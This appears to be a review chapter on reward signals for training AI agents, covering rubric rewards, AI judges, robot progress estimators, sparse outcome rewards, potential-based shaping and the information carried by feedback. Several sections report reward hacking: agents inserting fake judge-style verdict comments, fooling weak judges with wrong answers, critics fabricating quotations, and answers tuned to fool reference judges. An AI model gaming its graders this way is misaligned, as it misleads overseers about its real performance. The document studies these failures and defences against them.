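A rubric is a weighted checklist for one task. A person or a model writes it, and a judge decides whether an attempt meets each item. Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, turn the marks into a reward:

r = Σⱼ wⱼcⱼ / Σⱼ wⱼ

Here wⱼ is the weight of item j, and cⱼ is 1 if the attempt meets the item and 0 if not. Suppose the shopkeeper wants a short report on the year's sales. No test can distinguish a good report from a bad one, but a rubric could have three items, with the weights that Gunjal and colleagues give to essential, important and optional criteria.

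| Item | Weight | Draft A | Draft B | Draft C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The total covers all 12 months | 1.0 | Yes | No | Yes |
| The report explains why sales fell in spring | 0.7 | No | Yes | Yes |
| It fits on one page | 0.3 | No | Yes | No |
| Reward | | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.85 |

Three yes/no marks can carry up to three bits of information, compared with one for a single pass/fail mark. Adding the marks together loses some of that information. For example, drafts A and B get the same reward even though B has the wrong total.

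Gunjal and colleagues had language models write rubrics, averaging 7.5 items each, for about 40,000 medical and scientific questions, and used them to train a 7-billion-parameter model. Compared with training on a single overall score from 1 to 10, training on rubrics brought relative gains of up to 31% on HealthBench, a set of clinical conversations with checklists written by physicians, and up to 7% on GPQA-Diamond.

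| What the judge received in training | Score |
|---|---|
| The answer alone | 23.9% |
| A reference answer | 31.7% |
| A rubric that a model wrote without a reference answer | 32.0% |
| A rubric that people wrote | 34.8% |
| A rubric that a model wrote from a reference answer | 35.9% |

Showing the judge a good answer without any rubric produced about two thirds of the full gain. In all three rubric rows, the judge read the checklist but gave one overall score, which worked better than adding up separate marks. The benefit seems to come mainly from telling the judge what to look for.

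HealthBench is also a favourable test because it scores answers against checklists, and because GPT-4o-mini, an inexpensive OpenAI model, graded answers in both training and the main tests. The gain on GPQA-Diamond, a multiple-choice test with known answers, is smaller but provides more independent evidence. Rubrics can also supplement known answers. The survey *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026) describes a study in which combining checkable rewards for closed problems with rubrics for open questions worked better than using either alone.

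GPT-4o-mini was a poor grader to train against. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained some agents with GPT-4o-mini as the grader and others with a stronger model, GPT-OSS-120B. They then had three top models from different companies check the rubric items that each grader had newly begun to credit. During training with GPT-4o-mini on medical questions, the share that all three rejected rose from 39% to 65%. With the stronger grader, it stayed between 15% and 21%.

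The most common error was to give credit for a rubric item that asks for two things when the answer supplied only one. The stronger grader made about a seventh as many errors, but the types of error occurred in nearly the same proportions, so Mahmoud and colleagues suspect that models are generally weak at checking rubrics.

Even when the grading is accurate, a checklist rewards only what it lists. Agents trained with the stronger grader gave more complete answers, but those answers were less accurate, less concise and less relevant. According to *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of errors in automatic grading, judges without the rubric preferred the untrained model on 78.4% of prompts.

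### Judging robots from images

Vision-language models, which process images as well as text, can extend AI feedback to robots. *RL-VLM-F* (2024) gives such a model a goal in words and two camera images. The model describes how well each image meets the goal, and a second query turns that description into a preference. The method trains a reward model on these preferences, much as Christiano and colleagues did with human comparisons.

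It is disputed whether AI models should give feedback as comparisons or as ratings. *Enhancing Rating-Based Reinforcement Learning to Effectively Leverage Feedback from Large Vision-Language Models* (2025) reports that ratings use the model's feedback more efficiently, in tests that included real robot manipulation. *Ordinal Credit Assignment* (2026) had two Gemini models judge written descriptions of attempts to land a simulated spacecraft, and both were more accurate when comparing attempts than when scoring them. The stronger model ranked attempts better than the weaker one but scored them worse, because it gave about half of the 2,046 descriptions either 0 or 9 out of 10, which produced many ties. The experiment involved no training, so it doesn't show which kind of feedback produces better agents.

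Newer systems estimate from video how far a task has progressed. If the estimate for a half-folded towel rises from 0.4 to 0.6, the robot can receive a reward of 0.2, and it loses 0.2 if the towel slips back. Each frame can then provide a reward without a human observer. *TOPReward* (2026) estimates progress from a general-purpose model's token probabilities, with no training for the task. It tracked progress across 130 real manipulation tasks on several kinds of robot, and its estimates also helped detect success and improve policies.

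*RoboReward* (2026) measured how accurate such judgements are by asking 22 models to rate the final progress of recorded attempts from 1 to 5. Its own 8-billion-parameter model, trained on this kind of label, was off by 0.67 points on average. GPT-5 mini was off by 0.69, and Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5, Google's robotics model, by 0.91. Always answering 3 would give an average error of 1.2 if all five ratings were equally common, so the models' ratings are informative, but they are often off by a full point. The average error also doesn't show whether a model tends to rate too high or too low. Random errors slow a robot's learning, but a model that always mistakes a near miss for success teaches the robot to stop before finishing the task.

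Tests that use only recordings of successful attempts can overlook this kind of failure. Progress rises with time in these recordings, so a model that only reported the fraction of the video elapsed would score very well, even though it would also reward a robot for standing still. *Progress Reward Modeling for Robotic Learning* (2026), a survey, therefore calls for tests on failures, reversals and recoveries.

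### Errors that judge and agent share

All these methods draw on human knowledge before the judge gives its first label. Bai and colleagues started from a model that had learned helpfulness from human comparisons, and the best rubrics came from reference answers. The robot judge in *RoboReward* learned from labelled attempts. AI feedback therefore applies earlier human work to many more attempts, and it can pass on the mistakes in that work.

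A judge can be useful without having more knowledge than the agent. In one of Lee and colleagues' experiments, the judge was the same model that training started from, and raters still preferred the trained version's replies 66% of the time. But a judge can't correct an error that it shares with the agent. If a model treats the end point of a Python range as included, it will write `range(1, 12)` to loop over the months of a year, and will approve the same loop when grading it.

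Using several judges helps only if their mistakes differ. If three judges each miss 10% of bugs independently, a majority vote misses 2.8%, but if they all miss the same bugs, the vote still misses 10%.

To measure this, Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, build on a statistic called error consistency:

k = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

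Two models that are each right 90% of the time and make unrelated mistakes will be both right or both wrong on 82% of questions. If they are instead both right or both wrong on 91%, k is 0.5. Goel and colleagues' version also accounts for the models' confidence and counts two different wrong answers as a disagreement.

All nine models tested as judges gave higher marks to models that resembled them, even after accounting for those models' accuracy. For example, Qwen2.5-72B judged Qwen2.5-7B right on 71% of questions and Llama-3.1-70B right on 67%. On multiple-choice versions of the questions, where the right answers were known, Qwen2.5-7B scored 41% and Llama-3.1-70B scored 51%. Models trained on a weaker model's labels also improved more when the two models differed more.

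Goel and colleagues also found that as models become more capable, their mistakes become more alike. Picking a judge from another company may therefore offer less protection in future.

### Judges weaker than the agents they grade

In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026), Kenton, Janzer and colleagues at Google DeepMind studied what happens when an agent has no stronger model to grade it. The judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, could solve about 67% of a set of competition-style mathematics problems. The agent started slightly below that level and soon passed it. The judge had no answer key, but the researchers used one to track the agent's true accuracy.

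The agent's reward kept rising while its accuracy peaked and then fell. It learned to add comments that looked like the judge's verdict instead of finding better solutions. About 90% of its answers contained these comments before a third of the training was over. Accuracy began to fall sooner when the researchers weakened the judge by removing its reasoning.

Their remedy was a debate in which the same model also learned to play a critic, which earned more reward the less the judge believed the solution. Accuracy peaked at 74.7%, compared with 72.6% without the critic and 77.3% with true answers as the reward. With the critic, accuracy also held up for much longer, which matters more because a developer without an answer key can't tell when to stop training.

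The critic also needed constraints. Without a word limit, it won nearly every debate by writing at length, and against the weakened judge it made up quotations from the solution. The agent also exploited a judge that compared two solutions, and did so faster than it exploited one that graded single solutions. So although comparisons are more accurate on fixed behaviour, that doesn't guarantee they stay reliable in training.

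A judge can fail even when it is no weaker than the agent. In *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, Wang (2026) trained two small models on grade-school problems against judges that were mostly larger. The table shows the 1.5-billion-parameter agent's results on 200 new problems, before and after 150 updates.

| Source of the reward | Answers the judge accepted | Answers that were right |
|---|---|---|
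| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 78% → 99% | 61% → 43% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 65% → 93% | 61% → 44% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 69% → 90% | 61% → 59% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 66% → 78% | 61% → 61% |
| True answers | – | 61% → 65% |

Even the best of these judges produced no measurable improvement. It accepted one solution in which every step was right except the last, which added 5, 8 and 28 to get 31. Across 12 pairings of judge and agent, agents fooled judges less when the judges started out better at telling right answers from wrong ones. Wang found weaker evidence that the gap in ability between judge and agent mattered, but 12 pairings are too few to separate the two explanations. The models were also far smaller than those in commercial use.

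Using better judges is the obvious solution, but they cost more. *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (2026) compared GPT-5 mini with GPT-5.2, which costs seven times as much. Their scores had a correlation of 0.84 over all answers but only 0.54 among answers to the same prompt. Methods such as GRPO learn from score differences between answers to the same prompt.

*Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) reports much better results with judges that reason before they answer. Agents trained with these judges scored highly with a stronger reference judge, partly because they had learned to write answers that fooled it too. An automatic check by a stronger model would therefore have made the training look successful.

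Humans therefore have to keep doing some checking during training. Mahmoud and colleagues compared their panel of three models with human graders before relying on it. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical review, describes methods that combine many biased AI labels with a few good human ones, though Lee and colleagues saw no gain from simply mixing AI and human labels.

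A person can estimate the share of wrong answers among those the judge accepted to within about seven percentage points by checking only 200 of them, chosen at random, however many answers the judge has graded. Repeating this check as the agent changes would have exposed most of the failures above. The person has to be able to tell when an answer is wrong, which is easy with a sum of three numbers and much harder with a long medical answer that meets every item on its checklist.

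## The case for sparse outcome rewards

In the experiments by Kenton and colleagues and by Wang, agents trained on true answers were more accurate than agents trained on any AI judge. Supporters of sparse outcome rewards expect this to hold generally. A test of the result measures what the developer wants, while a step mark, critique or teacher's score adds an opinion about how to achieve it, which may be wrong. Supporters accept that one result carries very little information but argue that it is usually enough.

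### How little a pass or fail carries

Suppose an agent writes 10,000 tokens per attempt and passes 1% of the time. The entropy of each pass/fail result is then 0.08 bits, or about 0.000008 bits per token. Toby Ord estimates that text carries 3 bits per token, so a text of the same length carries 30,000 bits, about 370,000 times as much as the result.

A pass rate of 50% would narrow the gap to a factor of 30,000, and the rest of the gap comes from the length of the attempt. Ord chose 10,000 tokens as a typical length because DeepSeek's R1 model used about 12,000 on an AIME problem. For tasks that take a person an hour or more, he guesses that an agent writes about a million tokens, so the reward provides at most a millionth of a bit per token.

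Dwarkesh Patel adds in *bits per sample* that an agent may spend most of its training at low pass rates. He argues from scaling laws that each tenfold improvement in the pass rate takes about the same amount of compute. An agent that starts by passing 1 in 100,000 attempts needs five such improvements to pass every time, and during the first three, each result provides at most 0.08 bits of information.

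Learning at low pass rates is also erratic. If an agent with a 1% pass rate makes 16 attempts per question, 85% of the groups contain no success, and GRPO learns nothing from them. GRPO divides each advantage by the standard deviation of the group's rewards, so in a group with one success, the success gets an advantage of +3.9 and each failure gets −0.26. A single lucky attempt can therefore have a large effect on the policy.

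Ord warns against reading too much into these ceilings, because much of the information in a text has little value. For example, the exact wording of a hasty forum comment matters to almost nobody, but an agent can nearly always use the knowledge that it failed.

### Why a few bits may be enough

Beren Millidge develops this point in his July 2026 essay *How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency*. He observes that reinforcement learning often takes a language model from barely managing a task to near-perfection in hundreds or thousands of updates, and sometimes brings strong gains in ten. Training a model on text teaches it to predict every token, including the many that don't affect whether a task succeeds. He argues that, for the task, the resulting updates are mostly noise, whereas every bit of a pass/fail result concerns success.

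The other half of his explanation is that the model is pretrained. It already knows the language and much of the subject, so a small change in the right direction can be enough. An Atari agent that starts from scratch has to learn both to see and to act from equally sparse rewards, which would explain why such agents needed so much more practice than people do.

As evidence that a few relevant bits beat many irrelevant ones, Millidge reports that training a model to imitate its own successful attempts works less well than policy-gradient training, even though imitation provides a target at every token. This result doesn't show that relevance is the reason. The model wrote those attempts itself, so the only new information in them is which ones passed, and imitation usually discards the failures.

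Part of the argument is that outcome rewards change a model by only a small amount of information, and researchers have measured this. John Schulman of Thinking Machines, quoted in *sft v rl* (2025), calculates that 32 attempts at each of 10,000 mathematics problems yield at most about 320,000 bits. The smallest standard adapter for an 8-billion-parameter model, a set of extra weights that developers train while the rest of the model stays fixed, has about 3 million parameters. *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?* (Tan, Du and Feng, 2026) reports at least 2 bits of storage per parameter in similar adapters on smaller Qwen models. At that rate, the adapter could hold almost 20 times as much information as the attempts yield. This fits the finding in Thinking Machines Lab's *LoRA Without Regret* that training an adapter can work as well as changing the whole model.

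Tan and colleagues also trained the same adapter on three-digit addition, once with worked answers and once with GRPO. At equal accuracy, the adapter trained on worked answers contained about three times as much information about the particular training examples. Millidge would expect this if many token-level bits are irrelevant to the skill, though three-digit addition is a very small test of the idea.

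The same researchers planted secret numbers in the answers to some training examples. A model trained on the answers stored 92% of the information in two-digit secrets and 60% of that in eight-digit ones. A model trained with GRPO stored none, because it rarely or never guessed a secret and so received no reward for it. This is an advantage if the secrets are private data, but a serious failure if they are facts the agent needs.

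Millidge suggests that a few bits of reward information work so quickly because less noisy updates let the model settle into finer valleys of the loss landscape, but he presents no experiment that tests this. He also assumes that the reward measures the goal perfectly.

He agrees with the critics that sparse rewards fail when the starting model almost never succeeds or when the task requires a lot of new information, such as learning a language from scratch. Developers therefore first train a model on relevant material until it succeeds often enough to learn from results. He also thinks the gains are limited to tasks similar to the rewarded ones. Ord, who argues the other side, similarly hypothesizes that reinforcement learning produces deep skill in narrow areas and that the shortage of bits limits its breadth.

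### When extra guidance changes the goal

Smaller rewards along the way give an agent more information than the outcome alone, but they can also teach it the wrong behaviour. In 1998, Randløv and Alstrøm rewarded an agent for riding a simulated bicycle towards a goal but didn't penalise it for riding away, and it rode in circles of 20 to 50 metres around the starting point.

The following year, Ng, Harada and Russell proved that one kind of bonus never causes this problem. Klassen (2016), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, a lecture on their paper, sets out the proof. The designer gives every state s a number Φ(s), called its potential, which might measure how close the state is to the goal. A move from s to s′ then earns the bonus

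F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

on top of the normal reward. Over a trajectory of T steps, the discounted bonuses add up to

(γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)) + γ(γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)) + … + γᵀ⁻¹(γΦ(s_T) − Φ(s_T₋₁)) = γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀)

In the total bonus, every potential between the first and the last is added once and subtracted once, so it cancels. This telescoping sum doesn't depend on the route between the start and the end. If the final potential is fixed at zero, every attempt from the same start receives the same total bonus, so the best policy doesn't change.

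Klassen illustrates this with a bicycle on a row of four squares. Each move along the row loses 1 point, and the move from the fourth square to the goal earns 100. There is no discounting (γ = 1). If the designer adds 3 points for every move towards the goal within the row, going forward earns 2 points and going back loses 1, so each round trip earns 1 point. The potential-based version gives the squares potentials of 0, 3, 6 and 9, and the goal a potential of 9. Going back then loses an extra 3 points.

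| Route from the first square | True reward | With 3 points per forward move | With the potential-based bonus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight to the goal | 97 | 106 | 106 |
| One round trip, then the goal | 95 | 107 | 104 |
| 100 round trips, then the goal | −103 | 206 | −94 |

The potential-based bonus adds 9 points to every route, so their ranking stays the same. With the simple bonus, the agent does best by never reaching the goal. Ng and colleagues also showed that any bonus of this kind that isn't potential-based changes the best policy in some environment.

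The theorem guarantees that the goal stays the same even when the designer chooses bad potentials, though these can slow learning. The ideal potential of a state is the highest return the agent can get from there, because the first good or bad move then affects the reward immediately. Wiewiora proves in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* that, for several learning algorithms, this bonus has the same effect as starting the agent with different estimates of how good each action is, which the agent can then correct through experience.

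This gives developers a way to tell safer step rewards from riskier ones. A robot that gains 0.2 when it folds a towel further and loses 0.2 when the towel slips back receives a potential-based bonus, as long as the final estimate doesn't add to its total. But *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), an overview of the field, defines process rewards as a sum of step scores. An agent that earns a point for each correct step can then earn more by writing more correct steps. *Reward Granularity in RLVR* (2026) warns that process feedback without an overall constraint leads to long and unnecessary reasoning.

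The last term of the sum also affects which answer training favors. Suppose a model scores how promising a solution looks, and training rewards each rise in that score. If a persuasive wrong answer finishes on 0.9 and a clumsy right one on 0.3, the wrong answer gets an extra 0.6. Setting the score to zero after the last step removes this advantage, but then only the outcome reward determines which answer is better. Potential-based guidance can help an agent find a goal faster, but the outcome reward still has to specify that goal.

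Millidge also favours a sparse but accurate reward because more attempts average out noise but don't remove a systematic error in the guidance. With 100 times as many attempts, random noise in the average update falls to a tenth, but a score's bias towards longer answers stays the same. On this view, guidance is most useful when computing is scarce and becomes a hindrance as computing gets cheaper.

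### DeepSeek's experience with process reward models

The best-known evidence for sparse rewards is *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), in which the Chinese company DeepSeek trained a large pretrained model, R1-Zero, without first showing it human reasoning. A program checked the final answer or ran the code, and a rule checked the format, but nobody judged the reasoning. Accuracy on AIME 2024 rose from 15.6% to 77.9%, and the model learned to write longer answers, check its work and try other approaches.

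Training took 10,400 updates with 512 attempts each, or about 5.3 million attempts. At one bit per attempt, the verdicts on correctness carried at most 0.7 megabytes of information in total. But much of the model's ability came from pretraining. *DeepSeek-R1* notes that the pretraining data contained a great deal of mathematics and code, including web pages with answers written by OpenAI's models.

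DeepSeek had also tried process reward models and gives three reasons for dropping them:

- It is hard to define what counts as one step in general reasoning.
- It is hard to tell whether a step is correct. Labels from models may not be good enough, and people can't label enough steps.
- Agents learn to exploit a trained reward model, and retraining it takes computing power and complicates the process.

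DeepSeek found process reward models useful for choosing among finished answers and guiding a search, which agrees with Lightman and colleagues' results. In large-scale training, however, the models' benefits didn't justify the extra computation. *DeepSeek-R1* gives no scores for these attempts and says they don't rule out the approach.

DeepSeek's complaint about exploitation also applies to trained reward models that score only the final answer. It avoided all trained reward models for reasoning tasks, so its experience is better evidence for checking answers by rule than for giving feedback only at the end.

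DeepSeek also used more than outcome rewards to train the finished R1 model, because checking answers measured only part of what the company wanted. R1-Zero's reasoning was hard to read and sometimes mixed English and Chinese, which its reward didn't penalise. For R1, DeepSeek added examples of readable reasoning, a reward for sticking to one language, and reward models trained to judge helpfulness and safety. The language reward slightly lowered performance but made the reasoning easier to read. DeepSeek used the preference-based rewards only in the last 400 of the 1,700 updates in the second stage, because longer training on them risked teaching the model to exploit them.

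### Learning from consequences instead of opinions

Supporters also argue that relying on human opinion limits how good an agent can become. In *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025), David Silver and Richard Sutton argue that when an expert approves or rejects a plan before anyone has tried it, the agent can't learn a strategy that the expert undervalues. They therefore favour "grounded" rewards, which measure what happens after the agent acts.

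A health assistant could learn from a user's resting heart rate and sleep, a language tutor from exam results, and a materials science agent from the measured strength of a new alloy. People can also provide grounded rewards. Silver and Sutton contrast an expert who judges a cake recipe with someone who eats the cake and reports whether it tasted good.

The argument also applies to individual steps, since an action can look harmful at first and still contribute to a better result, like the sales agent's detour through the wrong folder. Silver and Sutton add that an agent trained to copy human reasoning will copy its mistakes. For example, an agent trained on expert reasoning from 300 years ago might have explained physics in Newton's terms, and would have needed experiments to get beyond them.

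Advocates' best recent example is AlphaProof, a mathematics program from Google DeepMind. It began with about 100,000 formal proofs based on human work, generated another 100 million by practicing with a proof checker, and reached medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. But a proof checker is an unusually reliable source of reward. A health assistant's reward depends on someone choosing the right measurements, and a tutor rewarded for exam results may teach exam technique rather than the subject.

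Silver and Sutton recognise part of this problem. They propose a reward model that combines measurements according to the user's goal and changes when the user is dissatisfied. A small amount of human feedback would then direct a large amount of learning from consequences. The proposal is untested and still relies on a learned reward.

### What later studies add

Several later methods try to get denser feedback without asking anyone to judge steps. *Attention as a Compass* (2025) describes a line of work that samples continuations, as *Math-Shepherd* did, but does so during training and uses them to score steps directly. This avoids training a separate process reward model, and it reduces the risk of exploitation because the scores still come from outcomes.

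*Where Hindsight Credit Can Reside* (2026) gives a reason why denser feedback may matter at only a few tokens. GRPO gives every token equal credit, which ignores that the model could hardly have written most of them differently. According to the paper's analysis, training on these routine tokens alone should bring modest or short-lived gains, while training on tokens where the model is uncertain can bring lasting ones.

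Direct comparisons give mixed results. In the held-out tests of self-distillation, GRPO improved agents on new problems and SDPO did not. But in a controlled study of logical reasoning, *Reasoning Depth and Environment Complexity* (2026), training on final answers alone made models worse than before at abductive problems, which require working back from an observation to its explanation. Giving 20% of the reward weight to matching a reference line of reasoning reversed the decline. However, the study's main scores require correct reasoning as well as a correct answer, which favours models trained on reasoning, and most real tasks have no reference reasoning to match.

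### Where outcome rewards run out

The most serious objection is that an agent learns nothing from a pass/fail reward if it never succeeds. At a pass rate of 1 in 10,000, an agent that writes 10,000 tokens per attempt produces about 100 million tokens for each success. Supporters answer that developers can start with easier tasks and move to harder ones as the agent improves, which keeps the pass rate high enough for it to learn. This works only if there are easier tasks that prepare the agent for the hard one.

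Model size affects this too. *DeepSeek-R1* reports that early experiments with 7-billion- and 16-billion-parameter models brought no meaningful improvement on the AIME, while models with 32 billion or more parameters improved substantially. A later run succeeded with a 7-billion-parameter model specialised in mathematics, so a model's prior training seems to matter as well as its size.

When a better teacher is available, dense targets can be far more effective. DeepSeek trained a 32-billion-parameter model by reinforcement learning for over 10,000 updates, after which it scored 47.0% on AIME 2024. A model of the same size scored 72.6% after training on 800,000 examples produced with R1. However, R1 was itself trained by reinforcement learning, and *DeepSeek-R1* argues that going beyond existing abilities may still require more reinforcement learning.

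In a longer task, a single result covers more actions. If an agent runs a project for a month and then receives a pass or fail, it has little chance of working out which decision mattered. Waiting for results also slows training. In early 2025, DeepSeek had not applied reinforcement learning extensively to software engineering because each evaluation took too long, and R1 improved little on those tasks over the company's previous model.

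People learn much more from a long project than whether it succeeded. Patel gives the example of an entrepreneur whose first company fails but who gains a better understanding of customers, staff and money. An agent's observations contain similar information, such as error messages, but a pass/fail reward gives it no direct way to learn from this information.

Developers generally can't label a physical robot's steps by running continuations from each one, because the robot can't return to the same situation at will. *Learning Process Rewards via Success Visitation Matching for Efficient RL* (2026) presents a method that learns step rewards from successful attempts instead, so the robot still needs some successes.

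Many goals also have no reliable checker. DeepSeek couldn't write a rule that recognises good writing, so for such tasks it used human-written data and only a few hundred reinforcement learning updates. All the available signals for these tasks are imperfect, so the argument that outcomes measure the real goal no longer applies.

### A comparison that could settle the dispute

A fair test would start several agents from the same model and give them the same problems and the same total compute, including what is used for the teacher's scoring, the continuations that label steps and the training of any reward model. Adhinarta and colleagues gave every method the same number of updates, which doesn't equalise compute.

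One agent would learn from outcomes alone. Others would receive the same outcomes plus a potential-based bonus, summed step scores, or a teacher's token scores. Another should receive token scores based on the solution to a different problem, as in Adhinarta and colleagues' test of OPSD, because any benefit from those scores can't come from information in the correct solution.

The researchers would fix the stopping point in advance because SDPO's early lead over GRPO did not last on two of the models. They would repeat each run on several model families, then test the agents on new problems of the same kind and on other subjects. To detect any loss of variety, they should also record how often each agent solves a problem at least once in many attempts.

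The most informative variables to vary would be the agent's starting pass rate and the length of the task. If outcome rewards are enough, extra guidance should bring no lasting benefit on new problems once an agent passes, say, 10% of the time, even on long tasks. If dense feedback matters in itself, the benefit of guidance should grow with task length at the same pass rate. If guidance helps only agents that almost never succeed, developers should use it to get an agent started and then train on outcomes alone.

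## What each signal costs and how much it tells the learner

A developer with a limited budget must decide which kind of guidance to pay for beyond the outcome. The kinds are hard to compare because they take such different forms, such as a choice between two clips, a push on a robot's arm or a sentence. *Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (Jeon, Milli and Dragan, 2020) puts them on a common scale by treating each one as a choice from several options, which the person probably made because it led to better behaviour than the others would have.

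### Every signal as a choice

A reward function scores behaviour, so an agent can't apply it directly to a sentence or a press of an off switch. It first has to work out what each of the person's options would make it do. Jeon and colleagues call this translation grounding, and write ψ(c) for the behaviour that option c leads to. If the person has the reward function r in mind, they choose c with probability

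P(c | r) = exp(β · r(ψ(c))) / Σ exp(β · r(ψ(c′)))

The sum covers every option c′ that the person had. β measures how reliably they pick the option with the highest reward. At β = 0 they choose at random, and when β is large they almost always pick that option. With two clips and β = 1, this is the Bradley-Terry formula that Christiano and colleagues used. The agent starts with a belief about which reward functions are likely and updates it by Bayes' rule after each choice.

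| Signal | The person's options | What each option leads to |
|---|---|---|
| Comparison | The two attempts on show | That attempt |
| Correction | Every change the person could have made | The agent's plan with that change |
| Instruction | Every sentence the person might have said | Any behaviour that fits the sentence, all equally likely |
| Switching off | Pressing the switch or doing nothing | Staying still from now on, or carrying on |

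Other signals fit with a little more work. Punishment, for example, translates into the behaviour the person expected to see. This agrees with MacGlashan and colleagues' finding that people rate an agent relative to what they expected it to do.

The options that the person rejected also carry information. Standing still would satisfy the instruction "Do not go into the water", but someone who wanted the robot to stand still would have said so. A robot can infer this by considering what else the person could have said. The same reasoning applies to the choice between kinds of signal. In a simulation by Jeon and colleagues, a person could either redirect a robot near some lava or switch it off. An agent that considered why the person had used the switch instead of a correction ruled out more reward functions than one that considered only the switch.

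### How many bits each choice carries

Suppose a robot vacuum has to learn whether its owner wants the rug cleaned or left alone, and likewise for the floor under the bed. The four possible reward functions are equally likely, so the robot needs 2 bits of information to identify the right one. A plan earns one point for each of the two wishes it meets.

- Comparison: the robot offers to clean only the rug or to clean neither place. The plans differ only on the rug, so an answer without errors leaves two of the four reward functions. It carries 1 bit.
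- Correction: the owner can change the robot's plan into any of the four. The result leaves one reward function, so the correction carries 2 bits.
- Instruction: "Leave the rug alone" carries 1 bit if the owner could talk only about the rug. A sentence that settles both questions carries 2.
- Switching off: the robot sets out to clean both places, and the owner can stop it before it starts. An owner who wants neither place cleaned presses the switch, and one who wants both cleaned doesn't. An owner who wants one of the two cleaned gets one point either way, so chooses at random.

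The expected information is the agent's uncertainty about the answer minus the uncertainty that would remain if it knew the reward function:

I = H(answer) − average of H(answer | r)

Before the owner decides, the robot assigns a 50% probability to the switch being used, which is 1 bit of uncertainty. Half of the possible owners choose at random, so 0.5 bits of that uncertainty are unrelated to the owner's wishes. The switch therefore provides 0.5 bits of information about those wishes, half as much as the comparison, although both have two options.

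People also make mistakes. At β = 1, an owner choosing between two plans that differ by one point picks the better one only 73% of the time, and the figures change substantially.

| Signal | Without errors | At β = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Comparison about the rug | 1 bit | 0.16 bits |
| Correction to any of the four plans | 2 bits | 0.32 bits |
| Instruction about the rug only | 1 bit | 0.16 bits |
| Switching off | 0.5 bits | 0.24 bits |

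The switch now tells the learner more than the comparison does. Owners with a strong view see a gap of two points between stopping and carrying on, so they choose correctly 88% of the time. How much a signal tells the learner therefore depends on the gap between the options as well as the number of options.

The table uses the same β for every signal, which overstates how much the correction tells the learner. Changing a plan usually takes more skill than picking one of two, and Jeon and colleagues allow each kind of signal its own β. If the owner gets each half of the correction wrong 11% of the time, the correction carries only 1 bit, the same as an error-free comparison.

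Jeon and colleagues also tested which signal an agent should request. In grid worlds with three unknown reward weights, a simulated person who never made mistakes could give demonstrations or answer comparisons, and the agent always chose the signal it expected to narrow down the weights most. Demonstrations were best at the start and comparisons later. One likely reason is that a demonstration reveals only which route is best. Once all the remaining reward functions have the same best route, another demonstration adds nothing, but a comparison between two flawed routes can still narrow down the weights. The agent that could request both did better than one with demonstrations alone and learned in fewer rounds than one with comparisons alone. The simulation did not take into account that demonstrations usually take longer to give.

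### Choosing the next question

An agent can also choose which question to ask. Suppose a household robot considers every speed between 0 and 10 metres per second equally likely to be the right one for fetching a plate. It could split the range in half by asking whether its owner prefers 4.9 or 5.1, but the owner can't see the difference, so the answer would be close to random. Bıyık, Palan and colleagues (2019) use this example in *Asking Easy Questions* to criticise volume removal, a popular method that looks for the question expected to eliminate the most candidate reward functions. They prove that volume removal gives its highest possible score to a question with two identical options. The method has worked in practice only because the search for the best question usually gets stuck on a more useful one.

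They instead maximise I, the expected information from the formula above. A question scores well if the robot can't predict the answer but the person can give it confidently, so a question with identical options scores zero.

In four simulated tasks, this method learned the right weights from fewer questions than volume removal did. Bıyık and colleagues then questioned 15 people about two simulations and 12 people about a real robot, using 15 questions from each method in random order. People found this method's questions easier on every task, and on the two simulations they also preferred the resulting behaviour. The groups were small, but people did not know which method had produced each question.

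Bıyık and colleagues subtract a penalty for effort from the information that each question should provide, and have the robot stop asking when even the best question scores below zero. Stopping then is optimal under their assumptions, because a question tends to become less informative as the robot learns, so none will be worth the effort later.

Subtracting effort from information requires an exchange rate between the two, and the signal with the highest score may not be the one that gives the most information per second. Suppose the vacuum's designer decides that one bit is worth 10 seconds of the owner's time. A comparison that gives 1 bit in 4 seconds scores 10 − 4 = 6, and a correction that gives 2 bits in 12 seconds scores 20 − 12 = 8, so the robot asks for the correction. But two comparisons, one about the rug and one about the bed, would give the same 2 bits in 8 seconds.

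In tests of the stopping rule, the researchers based a question's cost on how hard it was to interpret, and set the level of that cost in advance so that questioning would end about when learning levelled off. With simulated users, the robot stopped close to the best point. *Learning Reward Functions from Diverse Sources of Human Feedback* (2020), which combines demonstrations with comparisons, reports the same for its version of the rule. These results support the rule once the exchange rate between cost and information has been set, but they don't show how to set it for real people.

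### What no amount of data can reveal

Asking more questions of the same kind doesn't always help the learner, because two different reward functions can produce the same answers to every such question. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) shows which differences between reward functions each kind of signal can't reveal, even with unlimited data.

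A learner can't tell from comparisons of whole attempts whether the reward includes a potential-based bonus whose potential is the same in every starting state. This ambiguity is harmless because such bonuses don't change the best policy.

Even perfect comparisons can leave an agent without enough information to choose between a safe option and a risky one. Suppose an agent knows that people rank three outcomes as good, middling and bad, but it can't ask them to compare attempts that combine these outcomes. The values might be 10, 9 and 0, or 10, 1 and 0. The agent must choose between a certain middling outcome and a coin toss between good and bad, which is worth 5 on average. It should take the certain outcome in the first case and the coin toss in the second, but the ranking is the same in both.

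People who sometimes choose the worse of two options can reveal more than people who never do, because the agent can infer how much better one option is from how often they choose the other. Skalse and colleagues stress that this depends on the exact pattern of errors and on asking about each pair many times. If a person's errors follow a different pattern from the one the agent assumes, its estimate will be precise but wrong. Asking people to compare gambles can also reveal the size of the difference.

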